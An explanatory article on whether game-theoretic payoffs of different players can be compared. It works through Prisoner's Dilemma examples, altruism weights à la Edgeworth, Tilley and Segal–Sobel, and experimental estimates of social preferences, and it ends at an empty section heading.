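# Interpersonal comparison of utility in game theory: can one player's payoff be weighed against another's?

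## What does a payoff measure, and why can two players' payoffs not simply be compared?

An interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgement that compares one person's welfare with another's, such as that Adam is better off than Eve, or that some change would help Eve more than it would hurt Adam. People make such judgements all the time. The economist John Harsanyi (2008) gives the example, in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, of someone who has a ticket to a Mozart concert, cannot go, and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Economists have been warier. Lionel Robbins denied in 1932 that there is any way to compare two people's satisfactions, and some students still learn this as settled doctrine. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2009) holds in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that if Robbins were right, a rational ethics would have almost no content.

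The problem can be stated exactly in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) defines a game as any situation in which people or animals interact. The players' plans of action are called strategies. Each combination of strategies leads to an outcome, and each player has a number, called a payoff, for every outcome. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others, meaning that no player could get a higher payoff by switching alone.

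The most famous game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Binmore's version, Adam and Eve each choose between two strategies, dove (cooperative) and hawk (aggressive). The first number in each cell of the payoff table is Adam's payoff and the second is Eve's.

| | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays dove | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Adam plays hawk | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Eve plays dove, Adam gets 3 from hawk and 2 from dove. If she plays hawk, he gets 1 from hawk and 0 from dove. Hawk is his best reply either way, and Eve faces the same choice, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to play hawk, although each would get more if both played dove.

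Finding the equilibrium required comparing Adam's payoffs only with his own other payoffs, and Eve's only with hers. The way theorists construct payoffs justifies no other comparisons. The table therefore doesn't show that the two players do equally well when both play dove, or that a lone hawk gains less (from 2 to 3) than the victim loses (from 2 to 0). Nor does it show that the players are best off in total when both play dove, even though the payoffs in that cell add up to 4, more than in any other.

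### A scale made of gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised the construction for the book on game theory they were writing in the early 1940s. They measured how much a person wants something by the size of the risk the person will take to get it. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, demonstrates the procedure by asking how many utils (units of utility) scratching his finger is worth to the philosopher David Hume.

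First, pick two outcomes that bracket everything under discussion: WIN, which is better than all the rest, and LOSE, which is worse. Give WIN the number 100 and LOSE the number 0. Then offer Hume a free lottery ticket, whose only prizes are WIN and LOSE, as an alternative to scratching his finger. While the chance of WIN is small he turns the ticket down. As the chance rises, he eventually switches. If he switches at 75 per cent, the ticket and the scratch are worth the same to him, and since the ticket averages 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75, so is the scratch. For any outcome x with a switching probability p, the rule is

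u(x) = p · u(WIN) + (1 − p) · u(LOSE).

This works for anyone who chooses consistently. Consistency means, among other things, that a person who prefers A to B and B to C does not prefer C to A, and that a person who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with A among its prizes to the same lottery with B in A's place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person behaves as though maximising the expected (average) value of u. Real people are often less consistent. Binmore thinks the theory predicts the behaviour of laboratory subjects at least as well as its rivals do, but concedes that it does not predict it very well.

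Nothing in the procedure dictated the numbers 100 and 0. With 212 for WIN and 32 for LOSE, the same switch at 75 per cent gives 0.75 × 212 + 0.25 × 32 = 167. Hume's tastes are what they were, just as 75 degrees Celsius and 167 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The choice of a zero and a unit is also all the freedom there is, because once WIN and LOSE have their numbers Hume's own switching points settle the rest. So a rule of the form

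u′ = cu + d, with c above 0,

leads from any utility scale for a person to any other scale for that person. In Hume's case c is 1.8 and d is 32.

Such a rescaling cannot change a player's choice. If a gamble leads to outcomes with utilities uᵢ and probabilities pᵢ, its expected utility on the new scale is Σpᵢ(cuᵢ + d) = cΣpᵢuᵢ + d, since the probabilities add up to 1. Because c is positive and both c and d are the same for every gamble, the gamble with the highest expected utility on the old scale also has the highest on the new one.

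For the same reason, rescaling doesn't change players' best replies or the Nash equilibria, even if each player has a different c and d. If we multiply Adam's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 10 and leave Eve's alone, hawk gives him 30 rather than 20 when Eve plays dove, and 10 rather than 0 when she plays hawk, so he still plays hawk. Tewolde (2021) proved a converse in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*. Among transformations that replace each payoff with some function of that same payoff, only positive rescalings leave the equilibria of every game unchanged, though the constant d may vary with what the opponents do.

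Totals are another matter. With Adam's payoffs ten times as large, the players together get 20 + 2 = 22 when both play dove, and 30 + 0 = 30 when Adam plays hawk against Eve's dove. The outcome with the largest total used to be mutual cooperation and is now Adam's exploitation of Eve, and neither player's preferences have changed at all. (Any factor above 2 will do it.)

### Two thermometers

Differences on one person's scale are meaningful. Suppose Adam's step from an outcome worth 40 utils to one worth 75 is bigger than his step from 10 to 30. Harsanyi points out that this is the same as saying Adam prefers an even chance of the 75 and the 10 (42.5 on average) to an even chance of the 40 and the 30 (35 on average), and somebody could offer him that bet. No bet can show whether a step for Adam is bigger than a step for Eve. Adam can choose among gambles that affect Eve as well as himself,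 but those choices reveal how *he* values the outcomes, so they go on his scale.

Binmore likens comparing two players' payoffs to judging which of two rooms is warmer from a thermometer in each, without knowing whether both use the same scale. If one reads 20 in Celsius and the other reads 60 in Fahrenheit, the room with the lower reading is warmer. Each thermometer can still show when its own room warms up, and whether it warmed more this morning than yesterday. Giving both players 100 for WIN and 0 for LOSE does not make their payoffs comparable without some further reason to think that as much is at stake for Adam as for Eve. It would be like marking each thermometer 0 at the coldest its room has ever been and 100 at the warmest, which would still not show which room is warmer.

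The thermometer analogy makes utilities look easier to compare than they are. Anyone can carry a thermometer into the other room and work out the conversion, but there is no agreed way to do this with a person's utility scale. Much of the disagreement between Robbins and his opponents is about whether utility scales measure a common quantity, as thermometers do.

Still, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory does not rule out comparisons between people. It deals with one person's preferences at a time, and *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) points out that nothing in such a theory depends on whether comparisons are possible. Binmore suspects that the doctrine that they are impossible has survived because the theory does not address them. Anyone who wants to compare Adam's utils with Eve's has to add an assumption, and the debate should be about which assumption to add and on what grounds.

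### Levels, gains and rates of exchange

How much has to be added depends on the kind of comparison. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, gives exact definitions. A comparison of levels has the form "Adam's utility in state x is at least as great as Eve's in state y", or u_A(x) ≥ u_E(y). A comparison of units puts a number λ on the ratio of one person's gain or loss to another's:

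[u_A(x₁) − u_A(y₁)] / [u_E(x₂) − u_E(y₂)] = λ.

The looser claim that Adam gains more than Eve compares differences, and means that λ is above 1. List calls a comparison meaningful only if it holds on every scale that represents the people equally well. When each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, neither comparisons of levels between people nor ratios of one person's gain to another's meet this condition.

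Different rules for social choice need different comparisons of people's utilities. A utilitarian picks the option with the largest sum of utilities. Under the maximin rule, which Harsanyi discusses as a utility-based version of John Rawls's theory of justice, the best option is the one that gives the worst-off person the most utility. Suppose option X gives Adam 80 and Eve 30, and option Y gives them 50 each. A utilitarian picks X because its sum is 110 rather than 100, but Y is better under maximin because the worst-off person gets 50 rather than 30.

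| Eve's scale | X (Adam, Eve) | Y (Adam, Eve) | Larger sum | Better-off minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80, 30 | 50, 50 | X (110 to 100) | Y (50 to 30) |
| 60 added | 80, 90 | 50, 110 | X (170 to 160) | X (80 to 50) |
| Doubled | 80, 60 | 50, 100 | Y (150 to 140) | X (60 to 50) |

Adding 60 to Eve's utilities raises both sums equally, so the utilitarian ranking doesn't change. The maximin ranking reverses, because Eve is no longer the worse off under X. The utilitarian ranking therefore doesn't require comparing the players' levels of utility, but it does require a rate of exchange between their gains and losses. On the original scale, Adam loses 30 and Eve gains only 20 in a move from X to Y. Doubling her numbers turns that gain into 40, which exceeds Adam's loss. For a single choice between two options, it would be enough to know which change is larger. A rule for ranking many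 options, some of which combine several small gains for one player with a single large loss for the other, requires the actual ratio.

Applying maximin requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. Utilities that record only order are enough, provided that everyone's levels can be placed in one common order. Harsanyi thinks most everyday comparisons are of the utilitarian kind, about how much each person would gain. Someone with a spare concert ticket, for example, wants to know which friend's evening it would improve most, and that may not be the happiest friend.

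Harsanyi shows that on von Neumann–Morgenstern scales, anyone who accepts comparisons of utility levels must also accept comparisons of gains. Suppose that Adam at 20 is exactly as well off as Eve at 50, and Adam at 80 is exactly as well off as Eve at 70. Then a gain of 60 utils for him equals a gain of 20 for her, so one of her utils is worth three of his. Two matched points fix the whole conversion, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit, though the argument assumes that two such points exist. Accepting comparisons of gains does not require accepting comparisons of levels, because an exchange rate of three to one does not determine where Eve's zero lies relative to Adam's.

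### What a payoff already contains

Binmore bases the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma on the theory of revealed preference, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose and leave aside what goes on in their heads. Adam's payoffs record what he would choose if he knew Eve's choice in advance, which makes it a decision for one person. If he would choose hawk knowing that Eve had chosen dove, that outcome is given a larger number than the one in which both play dove. His payoffs when Eve plays hawk are set in the same way. On this account, Adam's payoff for playing hawk against dove is 3 rather than 2 because he would choose hawk, so it is backwards to say that he plays hawk because 3 is more than 2.

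The theory assumes only that Adam pursues his aims consistently, whether he is greedy, afraid of prison, or generous. Nor are payoffs sums of money. Suppose that an experimenter pays out dollars according to the table above, and that Adam is fond of Eve and would rather they each get $2 than take $3 and leave her with nothing. His payoff for being the lone hawk is then lower than his payoff when both play dove, so he is not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the table of dollars looks like one.

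Aki Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, connects this with Binmore's distinction between modelling a game and analysing it. The modeller must include every motive in the payoffs, even sympathy and commitment to others, and the analyst may not add new ones afterwards. Lehtinen accepts this, and also that players who really are in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma will play hawk. But he denies that choices can *define* the payoffs. Play in the game shows at most what happens in equilibrium, and the players never get to choose among all the outcomes. Adam, for example, can never pick "both dove" over "both hawk". Asking what he would do if he already knew Eve's move puts him in a different situation.

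The extra freedom in Tewolde's theorem supports Lehtinen here. If we add 5 to Adam's payoff wherever Eve plays hawk, he gets 5 from dove and 6 from hawk in that column. Hawk is still his best reply whatever Eve does, so nobody who watched only his replies could detect the change. But he now prefers "both hawk", at 6, to "both dove", at 2, so from his side there is no longer a dilemma. To find out which table describes him, somebody would have to offer him choices between whole outcomes, including Eve's part in them, as the tickets for WIN and LOSE do. Those choices are made outside the game, and describing them as a way of learning Adam's preferences is at least as natural as saying that they create his preferences.

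The outcome of this dispute matters little for comparisons between people. On either view, Adam's payoff records how he ranks outcomes with everything taken into account, so if he cares about Eve, his payoff already reflects that. A model that represents altruism by adding Eve's weighted payoff to Adam's must therefore start from something narrower than his full payoff, or it will count his concern for Eve twice.

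## What happens when one player's payoff is weighted into another's?

The standard formula for a player who cares about another comes from a footnote in Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Edgeworth was studying how two parties, X and Y, settle on a contract when competition does not dictate the terms. A selfish X maximises only X's own utility, P. Edgeworth supposed that an X with some sympathy for Y would, in a calm moment, maximise P + λΠ, where Π is Y's utility and λ is what he called the coefficient of effective sympathy. Y likewise maximises Π + μP.

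For Adam and Eve the formula becomes

V_A = u_A + a · u_E.

Adam's *mixed payoff*, the number that goes in the game's payoff table, is V_A = u_A + a · u_E. Here u_A and u_E are *own payoffs*, which represent each player's preferences about only that player's own share of the outcome. If u_A already included Adam's concern for Eve, V_A would count that concern twice. Adam is selfish if the weight a is 0 and spiteful if it is negative. Eve's mixed payoff is V_E = u_E + b · u_A, where b is her own weight.

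Edgeworth's contract curve consists of the settlements that no change would improve for both parties at once. Between selfish parties, it runs from X's favourite settlement to Y's. Sympathy shortens the curve at both ends, because neither party wants to take everything. If λ and μ are both 1/2, and the parties can also agree on gambles, the settlements left on the curve are those that maximise P + rΠ for some r between 1/2 and 2. For selfish parties, r could be any positive number. When both coefficients reach 1, each party maximises P + Π, and the curve shrinks to the settlement with the largest total, which Edgeworth called the utilitarian point.

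Edgeworth could add P to Π because he assumed a common unit. A few pages later in *Mathematical Psychics*, he states as an axiom that all pleasures are commensurable, including those of different people. He suggests measuring pleasure in just-perceivable increments, which he counts as equal no matter who feels them. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come with no such axiom, and the formula multiplies a by a number measured in Eve's own arbitrary unit.

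### One half or one quarter

Suppose the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma are own payoffs. Adam's mixed payoffs are then as follows.

| | Eve plays dove | Eve plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays dove | 2 + 2a | 3a |
| Adam plays hawk | 3 | 1 + a |

Dove is better for Adam in the first column if 2 + 2a is more than 3, and in the second if 3a is more than 1 + a. Each condition holds exactly when a is above 1/2, so an Adam with a weight of 0.6 plays dove whatever Eve does. Binmore accepts this, and grants that the players would be better off if someone assigned them new payoffs that made them care more about each other.

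The two thresholds are equal here only because of the particular numbers. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, uses the same formula and gives the general thresholds. Let R be what each player gets when both cooperate, P what each gets when neither does, T what a lone hawk gets and S what the victim gets. Dove is the better reply to dove once a passes (T − R)/(R − S), and the better reply to hawk once a passes (P − S)/(T − P). If the lone hawk gets 3.5 instead of 3, the thresholds become 0.75 and 0.4. Adam would then play dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove if his weight were between them. Hashidate interprets the weight as how altruistic, as opposed to self-interested, a player is, and applies it to money, which has its own unit.

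Utils don't. Double all of Eve's numbers, which changes nothing about Eve, and Adam's mixed payoff when both play dove becomes 2 + 4a, against 3 for playing hawk. When Eve plays hawk he compares 6a with 1 + 2a. Both thresholds have fallen to 1/4. For a weight of 0.4, which lies between the old threshold and the new one, the formula gives these results:

| Eve's scale | Threshold | If Eve plays dove: dove, hawk | If Eve plays hawk: dove, hawk | Adam plays |
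|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 2.8, 3 | 1.2, 1.4 | hawk |
| Doubled | 1/4 | 3.6, 3 | 2.4, 1.8 | dove |

More generally, multiplying Eve's utils by any positive c makes the threshold 1/(2c), so we can set it to any positive value by choosing c. Adding a constant d to her utils has no effect on the threshold, since it adds the same amount, a · d, to each of Adam's mixed payoffs. The weight therefore depends on Eve's unit but not on her zero, so in the terms used earlier, it raises a problem about comparing gains, not levels.

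### What Adam's choices settle

Adam's behaviour does not depend on the scale we use for Eve's utility. The two rows of the table describe two different Adams. To describe the same man after doubling Eve's numbers, we have to halve the weight he gives them. With a weight of 0.2 on the doubled scale, he compares 2.8 with 3 and 1.2 with 1.4, as before, and plays hawk.

Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, give the general rule. If Adam's own payoffs are multiplied by c_A and Eve's by c_E, the same preferences return with the weight

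a′ = (c_A / c_E) · a.

They bring this up because their formula looks like a utilitarian sum, which does depend on the scales. They point out that their own model avoids this problem. Its weights can be inferred from choices, since Adam's choices can show how much Eve counts for him, whereas nobody's choices determine how much Adam should count in a social total.

Suppose Adam is just willing to give up his dessert to spare Eve the washing-up. If the dessert is worth 2 of his utils and a free evening is worth 5 of hers, the weight he puts on her payoff is 2/5, or 0.4. If we double her scale, the free evening is worth 10 and his weight is 0.2. Either way, the weight times Eve's gain equals 2 of Adam's utils, and his choices determine only that product. Adam can make the trade, and an observer can record it, without either having an opinion on whether Eve minds washing up more than Adam minds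 going without dessert.

So Adam's altruistic preferences need no interpersonal fact behind them, though they must have some structure for the formula to represent them. Segal and Sobel derive the formula by adapting Harsanyi's theorem about social welfare. They hold Eve's strategy fixed and assume that Adam chooses consistently among his own strategies, including randomised ones. They also assume that he is indifferent between any two strategies that give each player the same expected own payoff. V_A can then depend only on u_A and u_E, and because all three average over gambles in the same way, V_A must be a weighted sum of the other two. The weight on u_A is positive if Adam, choosing between two strategies that are equally good for Eve, prefers the one that is better for himself. Dividing by that weight gives u_A + a · u_E.

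The indifference condition requires Adam to adopt Eve's attitude to risk toward her own prizes, so he can't wish to protect her from a gamble that she would like to take. He also can't care whether their outcomes are correlated. An even chance that both win or both lose gives each of them the same expected own payoff as an even chance that one or the other wins alone. Yet many people would much prefer one of these gambles to the other, because they value fairness or want to share the other person's fate. The formula can't represent their preferences, however the payoffs are scaled.

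Even where the weighting fits, a game may reveal little about the weight. Segal and Sobel (2008), in *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity*, show that the weight is generally undetermined when a player has only two strategies, even after both utility scales are fixed. If Adam plays dove in the Prisoner's Dilemma, we learn only that his weight is at least 1/2 on the original scale. To measure it, we would have to vary trades like the one over dessert until he is indifferent.

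### Claims about how much he cares

People who use the formula usually describe both Adam's choices and the weight he gives Eve's payoff. Most of the natural descriptions of that weight compare Adam's utils with Eve's.

If Adam gives Eve's interests the same weight as his own, then presumably a, the weight on her payoff, is 1. But the same preferences of Adam's that make a equal to 1 on one scale for Eve's utility make it 1/2 on another and 10 on a third. He may be impartial, or heavily biased towards one of them. To find out which, we would need to know how one of her utils compares with one of his, and we cannot learn that from his trades.

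"Adam is as altruistic as Eve" also depends on the choice of scales. Suppose each has a weight of 0.4 for the other. If we double Eve's utils, Adam's weight for her falls to 0.2, while her weight for him rises to 0.8 because a given sacrifice now comes to twice as many of her utils. She now seems four times as altruistic as he is, although both would choose exactly as before (and both still play hawk). Computer scientists who study altruism in games often give everybody the same weight. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) defines "uniformly α-altruistic" games, in which every player's perceived cost mixes the player's own cost and the cost to society in the same proportions. This definition is clear when the costs are in a shared unit, such as minutes of travel, but if they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a game that is uniform on one choice of scales is not uniform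 on others.

Some claims about strength remain valid after rescaling. We can still call Adam benevolent or spiteful towards Eve, because rescaling doesn't change the sign of his weight on her payoff. We can also say how his weight changes from one situation to the next, as long as the two scales stay fixed. Segal and Sobel rely on this, since their players put more weight on an opponent who treats them well.

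In their example, two people, Adam and Eve, cook dinner together. Adam brings beef or pheasant, and Eve brings red or white wine. Adam prefers pheasant and red wine. Eve likes red wine with beef but hates white wine with it.

| | Eve brings red | Eve brings white |
|---|---|---|
| Adam brings beef | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| Adam brings pheasant | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

A selfish Adam always brings pheasant. If Eve brings red wine and her kindness raises the weight he puts on her payoff above 1/2, he returns the kindness by bringing beef. If she brings white and that lowers the weight below −1/10, he also brings beef, but to spoil her dinner. Doubling Eve's utils halves these thresholds to 1/4 and −1/20. Rescaling her utils doesn't change whether he went from wishing her well to wishing her ill, or whether his weight on her payoff doubled between two occasions.

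The product of the two players' weights, a · b, also stays the same. In the example with equal weights, 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.8 both equal 0.16. For positive weights, Eve's mixed payoff is b times (u_A + u_E/b), so she and Adam rank all outcomes alike if a = 1/b, that is, if a · b = 1. Weights of 1 and 1 satisfy this, as do weights of 1/2 and 2. Complete agreement between two altruists is therefore a fact about their preferences, which no choice of scale can create or remove, but whether they weight each other equally depends on the scale. Similarly, Edgeworth's contract curve shrinks to a point whenever λμ = 1, and only his axiom of commensurable pleasures makes that point the utilitarian one.

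### Tilley's altruists

The philosopher John Tilley (1999) shows how much these weights can matter in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*. He and several others had already argued that altruists can face Prisoner's Dilemmas of their own. In this paper he asks whether any particular kind of altruism rules them out.

Tilley's players, Hester and Lester, each care about the money they receive and about the other's utility from money. Tilley gives each player one curve for the utility of his or her own money and another that converts the co-player's utility into utility for this player. In his example, all four curves are straight lines that map 20 to 20 and 40 to 40, and each player gives each concern a weight of .5. If an outcome pays Hester x dollars and Lester y dollars, both have a final payoff of .5x + .5y, so they rank every outcome of every game alike. In a Prisoner's Dilemma,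 the players disagree about which of them should be the lone hawk, so no such dilemma can arise between Hester and Lester.

Tilley calls the remedy very tenuous. In the example below, the weights change slightly, to .45 on oneself and .55 on the other, and the players face a new game. Hester's number is listed first.

| Hester's and Lester's strategies | Money | Final payoffs, weights .5 and .5 | Final payoffs, weights .45 and .55 |
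|---|---|---|---|
| C and C | $20, $20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| C and D | $40, $0 | 20, 20 | 18, 22 |
| D and C | $0, $40 | 20, 20 | 22, 18 |
| D and D | $19, $19 | 19, 19 | 19, 19 |

Two selfish players would each play C, which brings in more money whatever the other does, and collect $20 each. With the new weights, D is better for Hester whatever Lester does (22 against 20 if he plays C, and 19 against 18 if he plays D), and the same is true for Lester. Because each tries to leave money to the other, both play D and get $19 instead of $20.

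The same dilemma can arise if each player puts any weight s above one half on the other's payoff. It arises whenever the prize for D and D is between 40(1 − s) and 20 dollars. That means between $18 and $20 when s is .55, and between $19.60 and $20 when s is .51.

Players can also end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they put too little weight on each other's payoffs. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, consider altruists who add α times the sum of everyone's payoffs to their own. They prove that, however large α is, every game is the altruistic version of some other game. So for every α, some game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma once the players' altruism is included. A weight of 1/2 on the other player's payoff was just enough to end the conflict between Adam and Eve, but it is too little if we change the own payoffs so that a lone hawk gets 6 and the victim −3.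 The mixed payoffs are then 3 each when both play dove, 4.5 for the hawk and 0 for the dove when only one does, and 1.5 each when neither does. These are 1.5 times the original payoffs of 2, 3, 0 and 1, so the players face the same dilemma as before.

Equal weights do not guarantee a good outcome either. Tilley describes a second game, in which the players get $9 each if they choose the same strategy, whether C or D. If only one of them plays C, that player gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both choose C and get $9 each. For the altruists with weights of .5, matching strategies are worth 9 to each player and mismatched ones are worth 5. There are now two equilibria, and neither player has a reason to expect one over the other, so they may well choose different strategies even though they want the same outcomes.

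These results all assume that weights such as .5 and .45 are meaningful, an issue Tilley addresses in a note. The weights multiply the heights of the curves, which are drawn on utility scales whose units are arbitrary. Suppose we double only the height of Hester's curve for her own money. With weights of .45 and .55, her final payoff from x dollars for herself and y for Lester is now .9x + .55y. If Lester plays C, she gets 29 from C and 22 from D. If he plays D, she gets 36 from C and about 27.6 from D. She takes the money in both cases, so the new dilemma disappears, although her weights are still .45 and .55. Doubling the curve has the same effect on her choices as changing the weights to about .62 and .38 on the original scale.

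Tilley therefore stipulates that a player who rescales one curve must rescale the other in the same way, and that the co-player, knowing this, must do the same to both of his or her own curves. If Hester doubles one curve, all four double, so every final payoff doubles and no ranking changes. Tilley expects players to agree to this if they want their weights to have a determinate meaning. Without the stipulation the weights mean nothing, because any pair of positive weights can represent any degree of positive concern if we choose the curves to fit.

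The stipulation preserves the ratio between Hester's units and Lester's, but it cannot show that the ratio was right to begin with. Tilley's main result does not depend on this, since it only requires that the two players rank outcomes alike. They can also do that with unequal weights, for example if each puts 1/3 on Hester's payoff and 2/3 on Lester's. But Tilley also remarks that Hester and Lester seem to display the impartiality that many ethical theories prescribe, and whether they are impartial does depend on the ratio. If one of Lester's utils stands for a far greater satisfaction than one of Hester's, counting them one for one favours Hester.

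### Choosing a convenient scale

A modeller could reply that every measurement needs a unit, and that people measure rooms even though the choice between feet and metres is arbitrary. The modeller could then choose a scale for Adam and a scale for Eve, state the weight on those scales, and analyse the game.

This is entirely right for predicting what Adam and Eve will do. Someone who works out from the dessert that Adam's weight is 0.4 can use that number in any other game between them, as long as both scales stay the same and the formula still fits him. A colleague who prefers other scales can convert the weight without changing the best replies, the equilibria, or whether Adam counts as kinder to Eve than he used to be.

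The form of the equation is also a harmless convention. Apt and Schäfer compare four formulas for altruism from the literature and prove them interchangeable. In the notation used here, Adam and Eve start to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma at a weight of 1/2. That weight is 1 in the formula where each player adds a multiple of the total payoff to his or her own, and 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 in the other three. A fixed rule converts each number into the others.

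A weight can mislead when it is separated from the utility scales it was defined on. Suppose Adam gives a weight of 0.4 to Eve's payoff and also to that of a neighbour, Seth. This does not mean he cares about them equally, because Seth's utils are a different unit from Eve's. Averaging many people's weights for many strangers would likewise combine numbers in different units, unless something outside the utilities, such as dollars or offspring, ties the units together.

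It also matters when a result depends on everyone's having the same weight, or on a total. Apt and Schäfer define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest α at which some outcome with the largest total payoff becomes a Nash equilibrium. They interpret a low level as a sign that the players are open to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a lone hawk gains 1 while the total drops from 4 to 3, so α has to be at least 1, and that is the selfishness level. Their abstract describes the measure as invariant under positive linear transformations of the payoffs. What they prove is that it does not change when *all* the players' payoffs are multiplied by the same factor, or when all go up by the same amount. As with Tilley's stipulation, the scales have to move together. Here is what happens if only Eve's payoffs change:

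| Eve's payoffs multiplied by | Largest total | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, when both play dove | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5, when both play dove | 3 |
| 2 | 6, when both play dove or when only Eve plays hawk | 1/3 |

The selfishness level triples, then falls to a third of its original value. In the last row, the outcome that becomes an equilibrium is the one in which Eve exploits Adam. If the payoffs are sums of money, this is no objection, since nobody would convert Eve's winnings into another currency and leave Adam's in dollars. If the payoffs are utils, the selfishness level depends on both the game and somebody's decision about how to compare the players.

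Could a different formula avoid the problem? Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, want artificial agents to learn to cooperate without accepting very unequal results, and they have each agent maximise the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the logarithm of the other's. For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, α must be at least

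(log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

Doubling Eve's payoffs adds log 2 to each of their logarithms, which cancels in every comparison Adam makes, so his threshold doesn't change. But the choice of zero now matters, and all payoffs must be positive, which rules out the original table with its 0 for the victim. Adding 1 to everyone's payoffs makes them all positive and gives Adam a threshold of about 0.26 for answering dove with dove. Adding another 1 to Eve's payoffs alone raises it to about 0.42. The zero on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale is as arbitrary as the unit, so whether an Adam with a weight of 0.3 cooperates would again depend on how somebody had chosen to write down Eve's utility.

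## In what unit do models of altruism measure the other player's gain?

Most researchers who fit models of altruism to real behaviour don't measure the other player's gain in utils. Economists usually measure it in money, psychologists in money or points, and biologists in offspring. These units are the same for every player, so researchers don't have to choose a utility scale for Eve before measuring how much weight Adam puts on her gain. It is less clear what they can infer from that weight about how much he cares for her.

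### Dollars

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, suppose that some people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they themselves have less. If Adam receives x_A dollars and Eve receives x_E, his utility is

U_A = x_A − α · max(x_E − x_A, 0) − β · max(x_A − x_E, 0),

where β is at least 0, below 1, and no larger than α. This is a weighted sum whose weights depend on who has more:

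U_A = (1 − β)x_A + βx_E if Adam has more,

U_A = (1 + α)x_A − αx_E if Eve has more.

When Adam is ahead and β is 0.5, he is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to Eve. When he is behind and α is 4, he would pay a dollar to make her lose more than $1.25.

Fehr and Schmidt use the formula to explain the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. Under their formula, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a third of the money if α is 1. In experiments, most offers are between 40 and 50 per cent, and responders often reject low ones.

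Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a more general formula:

U_A = (1 − w)x_A + w · x_E.

The weight w equals ρ when Adam has more than Eve and σ when he has less, and it drops by θ if she has treated him badly. Fehr and Schmidt's model is the case in which ρ is positive and σ is negative. If both are positive, Adam wants to help Eve even when she has more.

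To find out which is closer to the truth, Charness and Rabin ran 29 games in Barcelona and Berkeley, in which 467 participants made 1,697 decisions. In the simplest games, one person chose between two divisions of money and the other had no say. Here are some of the results, with Adam as the person who chose.

| First option (Eve, Adam) | Second option (Eve, Adam) | Share choosing the second |
|---|---|---|
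| 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 69% |
| 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 48% and 50% (two sessions) |
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 33% |
| 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 73% |
| 800, 200 | 0, 0 | 0% |

About half the participants gave up 25 units so that someone else could get 350 more and end up richer than them, which an aversion to inequality cannot explain. But relative position still mattered. In the third and fourth rows, the chooser could pay 100 units to give the other person 400, and far more people did so when it made the two equal than when it left the chooser with less.

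Across all 903 decisions by people in Adam's role, the best estimates were 0.424 for ρ and 0.023 for σ, which was not significantly different from zero. Bad treatment lowered the weight on the other person's gain by 0.111. On the estimates for ρ and σ, someone who was ahead would give up a dollar if the other person gained more than about $1.36, while someone who was behind would give the other's gain almost no weight. These are averages over people who differed a good deal, and Charness and Rabin caution that the estimates depend on which games they chose.

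Both formulas require us to compare levels as well as gains, because the weight Adam gives Eve's gain depends on which player has more. We can easily tell who has more in dollars. If x_A and x_E were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, we could put Eve ahead by adding a constant to her numbers, and so turn Adam's benevolence into envy.

### Social value orientation and points

Psychologists measure similar weights as *social value orientation*. They typically have a person choose among several divisions of money or points, and summarise the choices as an angle whose tangent is the weight on the other's payoff divided by the weight on one's own. An angle of 0° means the person considers only their own payoff, and 45° means they weight both payoffs equally. A negative angle means the person is competitive and would give up some of their own payoff to make the other worse off. The weight of 1/2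 at which Adam starts to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to about 27°.

A single angle cannot show whether a person likes others to do well or dislikes being ahead of them. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) separate these motives in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. In their main experiment, 73 students played dictator games, in which one player chooses between two divisions and the other can only accept the result. The students alternated between choosing and predicting what others would choose. Each of the four payoffs in a game was a random whole number of points from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games.

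Stanley and colleagues then compared 476 candidate utility functions, with a penalty for complexity. The best had seven parameters, including separate ones for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. On average, participants weighted their own payoffs about three times as heavily as the other player's. About 27 per cent put a negative weight on the other's payoff, and 16 per cent put a negative weight on their own.

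The winning function also raises payoffs to a power greater than 1, so even here, equal numbers of points don't represent equal gains. If the power were 2, a step from 4 points to 5 would count for 9, and a step from 1 to 2 would count for 3. Applying the same power to both players' points amounts to assuming that points matter to both in the same way. That is a reasonable guess about strangers in a game, but the experiment provides no way to check it. The students were also unpaid, so a ratio of three to one between points may not carry over to things they would mind giving up.

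### The rich player and the poor one

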